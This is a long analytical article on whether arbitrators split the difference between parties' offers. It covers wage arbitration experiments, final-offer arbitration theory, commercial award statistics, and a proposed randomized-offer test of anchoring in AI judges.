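| 12.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

In both estimates w falls, but its size differs between them, mostly for narrow gaps. In the published version of their first article, Bazerman and Farber conclude that the facts outweighed the offers in all cases. That fits the later column but not the top two rows of the earlier one. The analyses also differ on whether arbitrators treat the sides equally. In the first, the weights were roughly equal once w could vary, while in the later one the employer's offer had about twice the weight of the union's.

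A falling w limits what a party can gain by exaggerating. Bazerman and Farber give an example in which the facts suggest 6% and the employer offers 5%:

| Union's demand | w | Award |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.45 | 6.7% |
| 15% | 0.22 | 6.9% |
| 20% | 0.11 | 6.7% |

In the first row the midpoint is 7.5%, so the award is 0.45 × 7.5 + 0.55 × 6, or about 6.7%. By the same formula, the union does best with a demand of about 14%, which gets it just under 7%, almost a point more than the facts support. Beyond 14%, a higher demand lowers the award. The last row is an extrapolation, because no gap in the experiment was wider than about 12 points.

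The example also assumes that the employer does nothing in response. If the union asks for 15% and the employer cuts its offer to 2%, the award falls to 6.4%, less than the union would have got by asking for 10% against an offer of 5%. (Bazerman and Farber print 5.1%, but that figure leaves out the part of the award that comes from the offers.)

### Awards at the edge

About a quarter of the 1,522 awards exactly equalled one side's offer, and another 196 fell outside the range of the two offers. Farber and Bazerman attribute this to the study's design, which generated the offers at random. When both offers were far too low for the facts, some arbitrators awarded the union's full demand, while others ignored the offers and awarded more. Those who stopped at the union's demand were influenced by the offers, but they treated them as limits instead of compromising between them.

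For the later estimate of w in the table, the researchers assumed that a different decision process had produced the awards at or beyond an offer, and used only the remaining 62%. Bloom objects that this excludes many of the awards that the offers influenced most. He also argues that some of the offers must have looked like typing errors to the arbitrators, since real awards seldom equal an offer and hardly ever fall outside the range. His objection is a good reason to distrust the very low values in the later column. It applies less to the first estimate, which included every award from the 59 arbitrators.

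### Four real disputes with altered offers

Bloom repeated the experiment in 1984 with more realistic cases. He took four police pay disputes, in Camden, Mount Olive, Mahwah and North Bergen, from the New Jersey records of 1980 to 1983. Each arbitrator received the background of one dispute, the bargaining history, both sides' arguments and statistics, police salaries in ten other communities, and a summary of the factors state law required arbitrators to weigh.

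While preparing the files, Bloom noticed that the parties' arguments were never precise enough to imply one particular figure, so the same arguments could support any demand close to the real one. He therefore made three versions of each dispute, identical except for the final offers, and sent them to different arbitrators. He mailed 527 files and received 186 replies, only 55 of which contained an award.

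| City | Midpoint of the offers → average award, in % | Effect on the award of one extra point in the midpoint (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Camden | 7.0 → 6.3; 6.0 → 6.0; 6.0 → 4.9 | 0.79 (0.81) |
| Mount Olive | 8.6 → 7.7; 8.0 → 7.6; 7.2 → 7.2 | 0.37 (0.14) |
| Mahwah | 9.0 → 8.9; 8.0 → 7.5; 8.0 → 7.6 | 1.38 (0.61) |
| North Bergen | 7.0 → 7.0; 6.3 → 5.7; 4.5 → 4.3 | 0.98 (0.63) |

In North Bergen, arbitrators who read the same facts awarded an average of 7.0% or 4.3%, depending on which offers they saw. Across all four cities, Bloom estimated w at 0.88, which is not significantly different from 1, and the union's and employer's offers had almost identical weights. Once he accounted for the offers, the differences between the cities explained almost nothing more. He concluded that arbitrators tend to split the difference, with virtually no sign that they use the facts systematically.

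This is an average over many awards and is a poor guide to any one of them. Only 8 of the 55 awards were exactly at the midpoint, and a typical award was about 1.4 percentage points from the figure Bloom's statistical model predicted. Bloom thinks the arbitrators may well have studied the facts but disagreed about what followed from them. If one arbitrator cares most about the cost of living and another about the town's finances, their differences look like random noise when each decides only one case.

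Bloom also calculated that, if the arbitrators did not know the offers, about a third of their awards would fall outside a range from −8.5% to 15%. This spread is hard to believe. It comes from dividing the 1.4 points of scatter by 1 − w, or 0.12, and the estimate of w is so uncertain that 1 − w could be zero or several times larger than 0.12. We can therefore learn very little from the calculation.

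Every arbitrator added a paragraph of reasons, and nearly all justified the award by the facts. Their awards followed the midpoint closely, but unlike Simonson's students, they did not admit to choosing the middle. Written reasons may therefore be a poor way to detect splitting among professionals, who know which reasons are acceptable.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The disagreement is smaller than the two conclusions suggest. The standard error of Bloom's estimate is 0.28, so his data are compatible with values of w from about 0.31 to 1.45, a range that includes Bazerman and Farber's 0.36. In his 1987 paper, Bloom analysed the same 55 awards city by city (see the table's last column). He reads Camden, Mahwah and North Bergen as cases of splitting the difference, but the estimates for Camden and North Bergen are so imprecise that they are also compatible with no effect. The most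 precise estimate, from Mount Olive, is 0.37, which is significantly below 1 and almost the same as Bazerman and Farber's.

| | Bazerman and Farber | Bloom |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 25 invented | 4 real |
| Awards | 1,522 | 55 |
| Conventional awards per arbitrator | up to 25 | 1 |
| Case file | one paragraph | arguments, statistics and legal criteria |
| Offers | unrelated to the facts | close to the real offers |
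| Variation in awards explained by facts alone | 43% | 34% |
| Explained by offers alone | 20% | 45% |
| Explained by both | 48% | 45% |

If the true values do differ, the most likely reason is that Bloom's offers were more informative than Bazerman and Farber's. Real parties know their own dispute well, so their offers are evidence of what a reasonable settlement would be, and Bloom kept his altered offers close to the real ones. An arbitrator who gives such offers a lot of weight may be reasoning well. Bazerman and Farber's offers contained no information about the facts, so an arbitrator who knew this should have ignored them. But Bazerman and Farber did not tell the arbitrators this, and the arbitrators were used to informative offers. The weight of 0.36 may reflect a habit that works well in real cases but not in artificial ones.

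Bloom's 1987 paper adds a similar caution. Because his offers stayed close to the real ones, towns with a better case for a large rise also had higher offers. Arbitrators could therefore have used the facts indirectly, by trusting the offers to reflect them. His experiment shows that they made little systematic use of the facts beyond this indirect use, and that their awards also followed the arbitrary part of the offers.

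Bloom's experiment was also less able to detect an effect of the facts. Bazerman and Farber varied inflation and comparable wage rises by eight points each, and presented them in a paragraph with few other numbers. Bloom used only four sets of facts. His files also included statistics supporting both sides, which may have made arbitrators less sure of the right figure and more inclined to rely on the offers.

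In the same 1987 paper, Bloom tested whether w fell as the offers moved apart and found no evidence that it did. With 55 awards, he could easily have missed a real effect. Bazerman and Farber's data suit this question much better, although an offer was most likely to look absurd when the gap was widest.

Neither experiment could reproduce the pressure to please both sides, because the arbitrators were unpaid and no union or employer would see their awards. If arbitrators split the difference to get future work, they may do it more in real disputes. Bloom considers the opposite possibility, that unpaid volunteers split the difference to save effort, but he doubts it because they gave reasons tied to the facts. He also asked the arbitrators how well the exercise captured real arbitration, and 78% answered "reasonably well" or better.

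Both experiments show that experienced arbitrators make different awards on the same facts when the offers change. Bazerman and Farber's experiment also shows that the facts have a large effect of their own. These results count against both the theory that arbitrators ignore the offers and the theory that they simply split the difference.

### The random-offer test for an AI judge

Assigning offers at random solves Farber's problem because the offers then cannot depend on the award the parties expect. If the midpoint is randomly set at 4% or 6%, any average difference between the awards must come from the offers. An arbitrator who looks only at the facts makes the same award on average in both cases, while one who always splits the difference awards two percentage points more when the midpoint is 6%. In general, an arbitrator who gives the midpoint a weight of w awards w points more for every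 extra point in the midpoint.

A language model is easier to test than a human arbitrator, because it can decide the same dispute hundreds of times in separate conversations without remembering the earlier ones. A test could run as follows:

1. The experimenter writes a dispute in which the facts support a known figure, for example because the contract contains a formula for pay rises.
2. A computer draws the midpoint and the gap independently. Offers of 4% and 6%, 2% and 8%, and 0% and 10% all have a midpoint of 5%, so the experimenter can check whether w falls as the gap widens.
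3. Two advocates argue for the offers. Their arguments stay the same in every run and only the figures change, as in Bloom's files.
4. The judge may award any amount, and the experimenter records the exact figure.
5. In some runs the judge learns that a lottery chose the offers. In others it sees no offers at all.

The value of w is the slope of the line relating awards to midpoints. If a model's awards varied as much as those of Bloom's arbitrators, and the midpoints had a standard deviation of two points, 200 runs would measure w to within about 0.1. The runs in which the judge knows about the lottery settle the question Bazerman and Farber left open. A judge who knows the offers contain no information has no good reason to follow them, so any w above zero in these runs is an error. The runs without offers show what the judge awards on the facts alone and how much those awards vary.

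The experimenter should also estimate a separate weight for each side's offer, because a judge can follow one side's number without trying to compromise, which psychologists call anchoring. Campbell, Chao and colleagues (2016), in *Countering the Plaintiff's Anchor*, cite numerous studies in which the damages jurors awarded followed the amount the plaintiff's lawyer requested, regardless of the strength of the evidence. A judge who splits the difference responds about equally to both offers, as Bloom's arbitrators did.

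Exact figures matter because counting only verdicts at the midpoint would miss other compromises. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) reports how language models responded to conflicting instructions of equal authority. The model GLM-5.2 classified 47% of the responses as following one instruction and 29% as compromises, of which 54% were away from the midpoint.

Each model needs its own test, since models may differ as much as arbitrators do, and an average over several models could hide large differences in how often they split the difference. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes an experiment in which two models acted as jurors in the same 99 disputes. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the consumer in 3 of them and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14.

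No published study seems to have randomly varied two parties' offers before an AI judge. The closest is *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), in which eight language models rated texts with and without information about an earlier evaluation. Across about 185,000 valid ratings, this information lowered the average ratings of seven models, by amounts ranging from very small to fairly large. The effect was weaker for reviews of computer code than for creative writing, factual answers and summaries. Many AI judges would therefore probably respond to the parties' offers too, but the study used only a single earlier evaluation, so it does not show whether a judge given two opposing offers would choose a figure between them.

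## Final-offer arbitration, which forbids a middle award

Carl Stevens proposed final-offer arbitration in 1966 to prevent the chilling effect, in which parties who expect a compromise stop making concessions. He expected that if the arbitrator had to pick one side's last offer unchanged, unions and employers would make more reasonable offers and settle more disputes themselves.

Critics of conventional arbitration also feared that it could become a habit. Dworkin quotes one who called it an easy release "from the duties of responsible bargaining". Stevens proposed making arbitration riskier, so that a side with an unreasonable offer might lose outright to the other side's offer. Farber and Katz (1977), in *Interest Arbitration, Outcomes, and the Incentive to Bargain*, quote his hope that this uncertainty would compel both sides to "seek security in agreement".

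Major League Baseball has used the procedure for players' salaries since the 1970s, and several American states use variants for police officers and firefighters, who may not strike. *Divergent Expectations as a Cause of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Bazerman and Farber, 1987) reports that by 1981 ten states had final-offer laws for at least some public employees, and ten had conventional arbitration laws. Stevens may not have been the first to think of the procedure, since Geare mentions a claim that Val Scott, a Toronto engineer, used it in 1964.

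### Why compromise rewards exaggeration

In the weighted-award model of conventional arbitration, the chilling effect would come from w, the weight on the midpoint of the offers. If a union raises its demand by one percentage point, the midpoint rises by half a point and the award by w/2. At w = 0.36, raising the demand by ten points raises the award by 1.8 points. The employer gains just as much by lowering its offer by the same amount. If w never changes, neither side has a best offer, because a more extreme offer always gets that side a better award.

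Arbitrators may trust the offers less as they move apart, and then a higher demand has a second effect:

change in award per extra point = w/2 + (change in w) × (midpoint − award the facts suggest)

When only the union exaggerates, the midpoint rises above the figure the facts suggest, and the second term is negative and at some demand outweighs the first. If both sides exaggerate equally, the midpoint stays at that figure and the second term is zero, so each side can still gain w/2 by exaggerating slightly more, as long as w is above zero.

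The 1987 calculations by Bazerman and Farber use w = 0.259 − 1.53 × gap, which reaches zero when the offers are about 17 percentage points apart. Two sides who care only about the average award would therefore end up 17 points apart, and neither would have gained anything because the midpoint would not have moved. With the exponential curve from the first analysis of the same experiment, w never reaches zero, but at a gap of 30 points an extra point of exaggeration adds less than a hundredth of a point to the award.

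### The best final offers

Under the final-offer rule, a more extreme offer is worth more if it wins but is less likely to win. Suppose a baseball player and his club disagree about his salary. The arbitrator has a fair figure in mind and will pick whichever offer is nearer to it. Neither side knows that figure, but they agree on how likely each value is.

Call the player's demand u, the club's offer e and their midpoint M. Let P(M) be the probability that the fair figure is below M, in which case the club wins. Let f(M) be the probability density at M, meaning the probability per dollar that the fair figure falls there. The player's expected salary is:

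e × P(M) + u × (1 − P(M))

If the player asks for one more dollar, he gains a dollar whenever he wins, which has probability 1 − P(M). But the midpoint also moves up by 50 cents, so he now loses the cases where the fair figure lies in that 50-cent strip. Their probability is f(M)/2, and each costs him u − e. At his best demand the gain equals the loss. The same reasoning applies to a club that offers one dollar less, so there are two conditions:

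- for the player: 1 − P(M) = (u − e) × f(M)/2
- for the club: P(M) = (u − e) × f(M)/2

The right-hand sides are identical, so P(M) must be one half. The midpoint of the offers is therefore the median m, the figure that the fair salary is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. Putting one half into either condition gives the distance between the offers:

u − e = 1/f(m)

For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, this distance is σ√(2π), or about 2.5σ. *An Analysis of Dual-Issue Final-Offer Arbitration* (Powers, 2018) credits the result to Steven Brams and Samuel Merrill, who published it in 1983. The two conditions only rule out gains from small changes to an offer, and for some other distributions a party could still do better by changing its offer a lot.

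If the median is $5 million and σ is $400,000, the best offers are about $1 million apart, at $4.5 million and $5.5 million. The table shows what happens if the club offers $4.5 million and the player tries other demands.

| Player's demand | Chance that he wins | Expected salary |
|---|---|---|
| $5.0 million | 73% | $4.87 million |
| $5.5 million | 50% | $5.00 million |
| $6.0 million | 27% | $4.90 million |
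| $6.5 million | 11% | $4.71 million |

Raising the demand from $5.5 million to $6.5 million costs the player about $290,000 on average. Under conventional arbitration with a constant w of 0.36, the same increase would earn him $180,000.

The rule limits exaggeration but does not make the offers converge, a result Brams and Merrill put in their paper's subtitle, "There is no median convergence". In the example, both sides expect a fair figure of around $5 million, but neither offers that amount. The offers meet only if σ is zero, which means everyone knows what the arbitrator thinks. Vincent Crawford showed in 1979 that conventional and final-offer arbitration lead to the same result in this case.

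Real parties may dislike risk, which leads them to make more moderate offers to improve their chance of winning. Optimism leads them to make less moderate ones. In a bargaining experiment by Margaret Neale and Max Bazerman, negotiators estimated, on average, a 68% chance that the arbitrator would choose their offer, although only half of all offers can win.

### The same arbitrators under both rules

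Farber and Bazerman tested whether the rule changes the arbitrator's judgement as well as the award. For each of the 25 invented wage disputes, the 64 arbitrators gave a conventional award and then said which offer they would choose if they had to pick one. The researchers estimated what wage rise the arbitrators thought the facts justified, once from the awards and once from the picks.

The two estimates were very close. An extra point in comparable wage rises added 0.43 points to the justified rise by one estimate and 0.42 by the other. Averaged over all the disputes, the justified rises differed by about 0.1 points, and the largest difference in any one dispute was 0.6. Unmeasured influences had a correlation of 0.82 between the two forms of award, so an arbitrator who was unusually generous in one was usually generous in the other.

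Part of this agreement may come from the study's design. The arbitrators made each pick immediately after writing down their own award, and may have simply chosen the offer closer to it. Farber and Bazerman acknowledge this problem, but they needed both answers from the same person to calculate the correlation.

How much an arbitrator likes to compromise also can't be inferred from his picks. If he gives both offers equal weight, an arbitrator with w = 0.9 stays on the same side of the midpoint as one with w = 0 and so makes the same picks, like a judge who shrinks credences. The final-offer rule, like a forced choice in an AI debate, prevents a split award without changing the preference for one.

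Win rates are also poor evidence of bias. The arbitrators in the experiment chose the employer's offer 64% of the time, mainly because the randomly generated offers were too high for the facts, with an average midpoint of 10.7% when the facts justified about 9.5%. In New Jersey's police disputes, unions won most final-offer cases. Ashenfelter and Bloom, in *Models of Arbitrator Behavior*, attribute those victories to impartial arbitrators who applied the same standards as in conventional cases. If so, the unions must have made the more reasonable offers. Farber and Katz suggest that unions may do this because they bargain over their members' main source of income, and so have more reason than a public employer to avoid a bad loss.

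Impartial arbitrators can still disagree widely. In a typical dispute, the conventional awards had a standard deviation of about 1.75 percentage points, and all the arbitrators picked the same offer in only two of the 25 disputes. So the parties in the baseball example are right to be uncertain about the outcome, even if they know all the facts of their case.

### Do the parties settle more often?

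Field studies from the 1970s and 1980s generally found more negotiated settlements under final-offer arbitration than under conventional arbitration. In *Arbitration*, Benson (1998) considers this probably the strongest evidence that conventional arbitration discourages bargaining.

Massachusetts is a partial exception. Lipsky and Barocci (1977), in *Final-offer arbitration and public-safety employees*, concluded that the state's final-offer law probably led to more deadlocks in police and fire bargaining and made mediation less effective, although the state still compared well with others. Such field comparisons are hard to interpret because places with different laws also differ in their unions, budgets and bargaining habits.

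A laboratory experiment can hold those differences constant. In *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*, the arbitrators' fair awards came from the same distribution under each system. Disputes were much rarer when there was no arbitration and negotiators who failed to agree lost everything. Contrary to the usual expectation, final-offer arbitration did not produce fewer disputes than conventional arbitration. This weakens the case for the final-offer rule, since the experiment removed the main alternative explanations for the field results.

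Stevens's own explanation for more settlements may also fail if one side likes risk. Economists call the range of settlements that both sides prefer to arbitration the contract zone. In Farber and Katz's model, when the two sides have the same expectations, the contract zone equals half the variance of the award multiplied by the sum of their aversions to risk. More uncertainty therefore widens the zone if both sides dislike risk, but it can narrow or remove the zone if one side likes risk. A city government may like risk, for example, if it can blame the arbitrator for an expensive award and take the credit for a cheap one.

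The final-offer rule may not increase the risk. It removes the safe middle awards, but it also removes the extreme ones, and a party can reduce its own risk by moderating its offer. Bazerman and Farber calculated the result for wage disputes in which the fair award has a standard deviation of two percentage points. All figures in the table are in percentage points of wage increase.

| Both sides' aversion to risk | Contract zone, conventional | Contract zone, final-offer | Gap between offers, conventional | Gap between offers, final-offer |
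|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.25 | 16.5 | 4.5 |
| Medium | 1.8 | 0.7 | 13.2 | 2.5 |
| High | 3.2 | 0.7 | 9.8 | 1.8 |

Except at the lowest levels of risk aversion, conventional arbitration gives the parties a wider range of settlements that both would accept than final-offer arbitration does. If a wider range makes agreement more likely, conventional arbitration should also produce more settlements, but the field studies found the opposite.

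Bazerman and Farber suggest two other explanations. The first is that arbitrators often hear what each side offered during negotiations, so a union that plans to demand 10% at the hearing may be afraid to offer 8% beforehand. Each side risks less by making a concession when the best final offers are closer together. The second explanation is that the final-offer rule makes the risk of an extreme demand obvious, while under conventional arbitration many negotiators never work out how their offers affect the award.

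The calculated gaps are a reason for caution about the chilling effect. The model predicts that offers in conventional arbitration will be 10 to 17 points apart, but Bloom reports that real ones are typically only a few points apart, so parties evidently exaggerate much less than predicted. They may expect arbitrators to disregard unreasonable offers altogether, or they may not make the calculation.

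Evidence that arbitration becomes a habit is also mixed. Benson describes Janet Currie's study of 35 years of teachers' bargaining in British Columbia. Groups that had used arbitration in the previous round were at least ten per cent more likely to use it again, but groups with more past arbitrations in total were less likely to. Some groups may have found arbitration cheaper than a long negotiation. Benson argues that in such cases a rule designed to discourage arbitration is wasteful, because the aim should be to resolve disputes at the lowest total cost.

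### What the rule costs

Besides forbidding compromise, final-offer arbitration prevents an arbitrator from correcting two bad offers. If the facts support a rise of 7% and the parties offer 2% and 4%, the best available award is 4%. In such cases, some of Farber and Bazerman's arbitrators made awards outside the range of the offers, which the final-offer rule would forbid.

Small differences between cases can also produce large differences between awards. In the baseball example, a player whose fair salary is $4.99 million gets $4.5 million, and one whose fair salary is $5.01 million gets $5.5 million. The standard deviation of the awards is about $500,000, compared with $400,000 if the arbitrator awarded the figure he thought fair.

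The awards may be less accurate overall, depending on how strongly arbitrators would otherwise split the difference. Suppose the offers would also be centred on $5 million under conventional arbitration.

| Rule | Average distance from the figure the arbitrator thinks fair |
|---|---|
| Conventional, w = 0 | $0 |
| Conventional, w = 0.36 | $115,000 |
| Final-offer | $260,000 |
| Conventional, w = 1 | $320,000 |

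The final-offer rule gives more accurate awards only if w is above about 0.82. Bloom's estimate of 0.88 is just above this threshold but too imprecise to show whether w exceeds it, and Bazerman and Farber's 0.36 is far below it. At least when splitting is moderate, forbidding a middle award reduces accuracy more than splitting does, so the rule would be justified only if it led to better settlements.

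Some evidence of the damage comes from baseball. Benson cites a 1993 study by Paul Burgess and Daniel Marburger, who compared arbitrated salaries with negotiated ones and judged the arbitrated ones "low quality" because they tended to fall outside the range of negotiated settlements. In the equilibrium, awards should fall away from the centre even when both offers are sensible. But players who go to arbitration may differ from those who settle, so the rule may not account for the whole difference.

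### Disputes over several issues

Most contracts cover more than pay. The arbitrator may choose between the offers separately on each issue, or may have to accept one side's whole package. Choosing issue by issue allows a compromise, because the arbitrator can give the union its wage demand and the employer its proposal on sick leave. Stevens warned that whole packages could force a choice between two unworkable contracts. Similarly, Crawford noted that if both packages combine the issues badly, the arbitrator has to impose one of them even though another combination could have been better for both sides. He preferred to let each side submit several final offers.

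Powers defends having the arbitrator choose between whole packages, using a model of two issues that both have a money value. The fair figures for the two issues are positively correlated, and the arbitrator picks the package nearer to them overall. If each fair figure has a standard deviation of $1 million and the correlation is 0.5, each side's best offer on each issue is $1.25 million from the median when the arbitrator decides the issues separately, and $1.09 million from it when the arbitrator must choose a package. Both sides moderate their offers because an outrageous demand on one issue would endanger the whole package.

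Powers also finds that packages make the total award more variable, and argues that the extra risk encourages settlement. His formulas give a variance 50% higher in this example. But they treat the two separate rulings as independent, even though the fair figures are correlated in the model, so a side that wins on one issue is more likely to win on the other. Allowing for the correlation reduces the difference to about 12%, so packages add much less pressure to settle than Powers suggests.

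Farber and Bazerman describe a different system for public employees in Iowa, where the arbitrator could choose either side's offer or a neutral third party's recommendation. This let the arbitrator avoid two bad offers, but a recommendation that fell between them restored the middle option that Stevens wanted to remove.

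## Commercial arbitration: what lawyers believe and what award records show

Companies also use arbitration for disputes about contracts they have already signed, such as an unpaid invoice or a failed joint venture. A commercial arbitrator acts as a private judge, deciding first whether one side is liable and then how much it owes, rather than setting the terms of a new contract as a wage arbitrator does. Commercial arbitrators normally work without the final-offer rule and may award anything from nothing to the full claim. Lawyers often accuse them of "splitting the baby", after King Solomon's threat to cut a child in half to discover which of two women was its mother.

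### What lawyers believe

The best-known survey, by the American research institute RAND, asked company lawyers what they thought of arbitration compared with going to court. In Shontz, Kipperman and Soma (2011), *Business-to-Business Arbitration in the United States*, most respondents said that arbitrators tend to split awards rather than rule strongly for one party. Weber, Pascuzzo and colleagues (2014), in *Challenging the "Splitting the Baby" Myth in International Arbitration*, give the breakdown: 28% strongly agreed, 43% agreed, 14% were neutral, 14% disagreed or strongly disagreed, and 1% had no opinion. The lawyers who most often used arbitration clauses tended to disagree.

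The belief that arbitrators split the difference may put companies off arbitration. In a 1997 survey of the chief lawyers of Fortune 1000 corporations, 49.7% gave concern about compromise decisions as one reason for not using it. *Putting the Baby to Rest* (Greenbaum, 2015) cites an analysis of contracts from 21 of the largest public corporations, in which 77% of the consumer contracts required arbitration but only 6% of the contracts with other businesses did. RAND's researchers attribute companies' reluctance to arbitrate partly to this reputation for splitting.

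Queen Mary University of London's *2012 International Arbitration Survey* asked 710 respondents how often tribunals in their own cases had split the difference "unnecessarily", meaning that a court would probably not have done so in the same dispute. Overall, respondents said this happened in 17% of cases. Arbitrators put the figure at 5%, company lawyers at 18% and private lawyers at 20%.

The gap between arbitrators and lawyers does not show which group is right. Queen Mary University of London found a similar gap on delay. Arbitrators said 12% of their awards had taken unjustifiably long, while lawyers said about a third. Arbitrators may judge their own work more kindly, and lawyers may resent awards that gave their clients less than they wanted. The 17% is also compatible with RAND's 71%, since a lawyer who sees an unnecessary split in one case out of six could well agree that arbitrators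 "tend to" split.

### What the awards show

In 2001 Stephanie Keer and Richard Naimark published a study of 54 awards in international cases administered by the American Arbitration Association. *Busting Arbitration Myths* (Drahozal, 2008) reports that the average award was 50.53% of the amount claimed and the median was 46.66%. Of the claimants, 17 got nothing, 19 got everything, and the other 18 got amounts scattered between 10% and 90% of the claim. An average near 50% does not by itself show that arbitrators split the difference, because arbitrators who always ruled entirely for one side would produce the same average if each side won half the time.

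Other studies found the same U shape, with most awards near one end or the other.

| Awards | Number | Low awards | Middle awards | High awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keer and Naimark, international | 54 | 31% (nothing) | 33% (10–90% of the claim) | 35% (full claim) |
| AAA, domestic, study of 2000 | 4,479 | 42% (0–20%) | 28% (21–80%) | 30% (81–100%) |
| AAA, international, 2005 | 111 | 31% (0–20%) | 28% (21–80%) | 41% (81–100%) |
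| AAA, between businesses, 2017 | 2,547 | over 37% (0–40%) | 5.5% (41–60%) | nearly 57% (61–100%) |

The 2017 figures come from *ADR Does Not Mean Splitting the Baby* (Boyle and Lewin, 2019). The middle band covers a fifth of the range, so it would contain about 20% of awards if they were spread evenly. The actual share is barely a quarter of that. In 2005, 7% of awards fell between 41% and 60% of the claim.

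Two academic studies reached similar conclusions. Greenbaum examined a random sample of more than 400 confidential commercial awards and found few compromises, though they were more common in disputes between two companies than in those involving a consumer. Former judges were no less likely to compromise than other arbitrators.

*Beyond Baby-Splitting* (Colvin and Pike, 2013) covers all 440 employment cases that the AAA closed with an award in 2008. It separates agreements that employers impose on their whole workforce from those that individuals, often executives, negotiate.

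| Who brought the claim, and under which agreement | Cases | Claimant won | Award between 20% and 80% of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee, imposed by employer | 294 | 24.7% | 7.9% |
| Employee, individually negotiated | 99 | 64.6% | 26.0% |
| Employer, imposed by employer | 28 | 57.1% | 16.7% |
| Employer, individually negotiated | 19 | 66.7% | 40% |
| All cases | 440 | 37.5% | 15.6% |

Colvin and Pike used a much wider middle band than the AAA did for 2017, but still found only 15.6% of awards in it. The claimant most often received nothing, and the next most common result was more than 80% of the claim. They compare this pattern to that of a court, which awards damages only if it finds the defendant liable.

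Many of the zero awards are findings that nobody was liable, so they are weak evidence of how arbitrators choose an amount. Of the 37 claimants in Keer and Naimark's sample who won something, 18 received only part of their claim. In Colvin and Pike's cases, roughly two in five winners received between 20% and 80% of what they claimed. This figure is approximate because the share could be calculated for only some of the cases.

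### Why a share of the claim is a poor measure

AAA-ICDR, the AAA together with its international division, describes every award outside the 41–60% band as clearly in favour of one party. But the amount claimed is what one side asked for, which may be far from what the evidence supports. Four invented awards show how the measure can go wrong in either direction:

| Claim | Amount the evidence supports | Award | Share of claim | AAA's description | Actual error |
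|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | $5m | $5m | 50% | midrange | none |
| $10m | $10m | $6.5m | 65% | clearly for the claimant | $3.5m too low |
| $10m | nothing | $3m | 30% | clearly for the respondent | $3m too high |
| $20m | $10m | $5m | 25% | clearly for the respondent | $5m too low |

In the last row, the claimant doubled its claim and the arbitrator awarded half of what the claimant deserved, yet the award counts as a decisive defeat.

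The measure is also reliable only if the respondent admits owing little or nothing. If the respondent admits a share c of the claim, the midpoint between the two positions is (1 + c)/2 of the claim. For example, if a company admits owing $3 million of a $10 million claim, the midpoint is $6.5 million, or 65%. Once the respondent admits more than a fifth of the claim, an award that splits the difference exactly falls outside the AAA's band.

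Compromise can take forms other than halving. George (2015), in *The Hidden Amiable Compositeur*, accepts that the evidence refutes the idea that arbitrators thoughtlessly cut claims down the middle. She argues that people use "baby-splitting" for a wider range of unjustified results, such as a consolation prize for the losing side or an unexplained cut in the winner's damages. Tribunals can also compromise on legal costs, which these studies of awards leave out. In 20% of cases in the Queen Mary survey, tribunals left each side to pay its own costs and half the cost of the arbitration, although only 5% of respondents preferred that arrangement.

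However, a partial award is often correct. Soia Mentschikoff studied American commercial awards in 1961 and found that half were partial. She attributed these to arbitrators striking out items of damage that the facts or the law did not justify. Weber and colleagues quote a practitioner, Mark Kantor, who says that tribunals faced with incomplete evidence ask what the claimant's loss was "worth at least". That approach leads to awards below the claim even when the tribunal has no wish to please the respondent. When Colvin and Pike looked only at employment claims above $500,000, the U shape disappeared. Most awards were at or near the bottom of the range, and few claimants recovered most of what they had asked for. Arbitrators may have been reducing exaggerated claims or reluctant to award large sums.

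Settlements distort the records too. When both sides accept that money is owed and disagree only about how much, they can often settle on a figure between their positions. The cases that reach an award therefore probably include an unusually large share of disputes about liability, in which the claimant tends to get all or nothing.

The AAA has an interest in the result, because it earns its living from arbitration. It advertises the full version of its study under the subtitle *Countering Counsel Perception in Commercial B2B Arbitration Cases*, and Boyle and Lewin, who work for the AAA, recommend the figures as an answer to companies that object to arbitration. This is a good reason to distrust the choice of a narrow band and the word "clearly", but less reason to doubt the U shape, which Colvin and Pike also found. (They relied on the AAA's files, but did their own analysis.)

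The records and the lawyers' complaints are easier to reconcile when a wider band is used. In both AAA studies that allow the calculation, about 28% of awards were between 21% and 80% of the claim. If lawyers regard some of those awards as unnecessary compromises, their estimate of 17% of cases is not obviously wrong. Weber and colleagues conclude that checking it would require reading the reasoning of each award, not just the percentages.

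### An experiment with liability removed

Franck, van Aaken and colleagues (2017), in *Inside the Arbitrator's Mind*, avoided several of these problems by giving 98 arbitrators at an international congress the same invented case. A state had taken a developer's beachfront land, and both sides agreed that the state owed the market value. The state's expert valued the land at $1 million. The developer's expert valued it at $10 million in one version of the case and $50 million in an otherwise identical version.

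| Developer's valuation | Midpoint | Average award |
|---|---|---|
| $10m | $5.5m | $5.8m |
| $50m | $25.5m | $24.8m |

The arbitrators' average award was very close to the midpoint between the two sides' figures, but most arbitrators did not split the difference. Only 2 awarded exactly the midpoint, while 26 adopted the developer's figure and 13 the state's. Franck and colleagues conclude that arbitrators as a class do not split the difference.

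That conclusion depends on a very strict definition. More than half of the arbitrators (54 of 98) chose an amount between the two valuations. Franck and colleagues report that ten awards lay 44% of the way from the lower valuation to the higher one, and five lay 49% of the way. Awards of $5 million and $25 million would produce those percentages, so these 15 arbitrators probably halved the developer's claim and ignored the state's $1 million valuation. With them included, about one arbitrator in six chose a simple half.

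In the weighted-award model from wage arbitration, a high w does not prove that arbitrators compromise. The experiment's midpoint rose by $20 million between the two versions and its average award by $19 million, which gives a w of 0.95, even higher than Bloom's estimate for police pay. But arbitrators who each tossed a coin and adopted one expert's figure would produce a w of 1 without compromising. An experimenter who varies the offers before an AI judge therefore needs to check the distribution of individual awards as well as w.

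### Why arbitrators might compromise

The usual explanation for compromise awards, as in wage disputes, is that arbitrators want to be hired again. Drahozal quotes the American judge Richard Posner, who expected arbitrators to give each side "a partial victory (and therefore partial defeat)". Colvin and Pike point out that this argument depends on three assumptions: that parties want an arbitrator who favours them rather than a fair one, that the arbitrator cares equally about pleasing both, and that pleasing these two parties matters more than a general reputation for integrity.

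The second assumption is doubtful in many employment disputes. A large employer may need an arbitrator again, but a dismissed worker probably won't, so the same motive could lead the arbitrator to favour the employer instead of splitting the difference. Employees' low success rate under imposed agreements fits this idea, but their claims could equally have been weaker.

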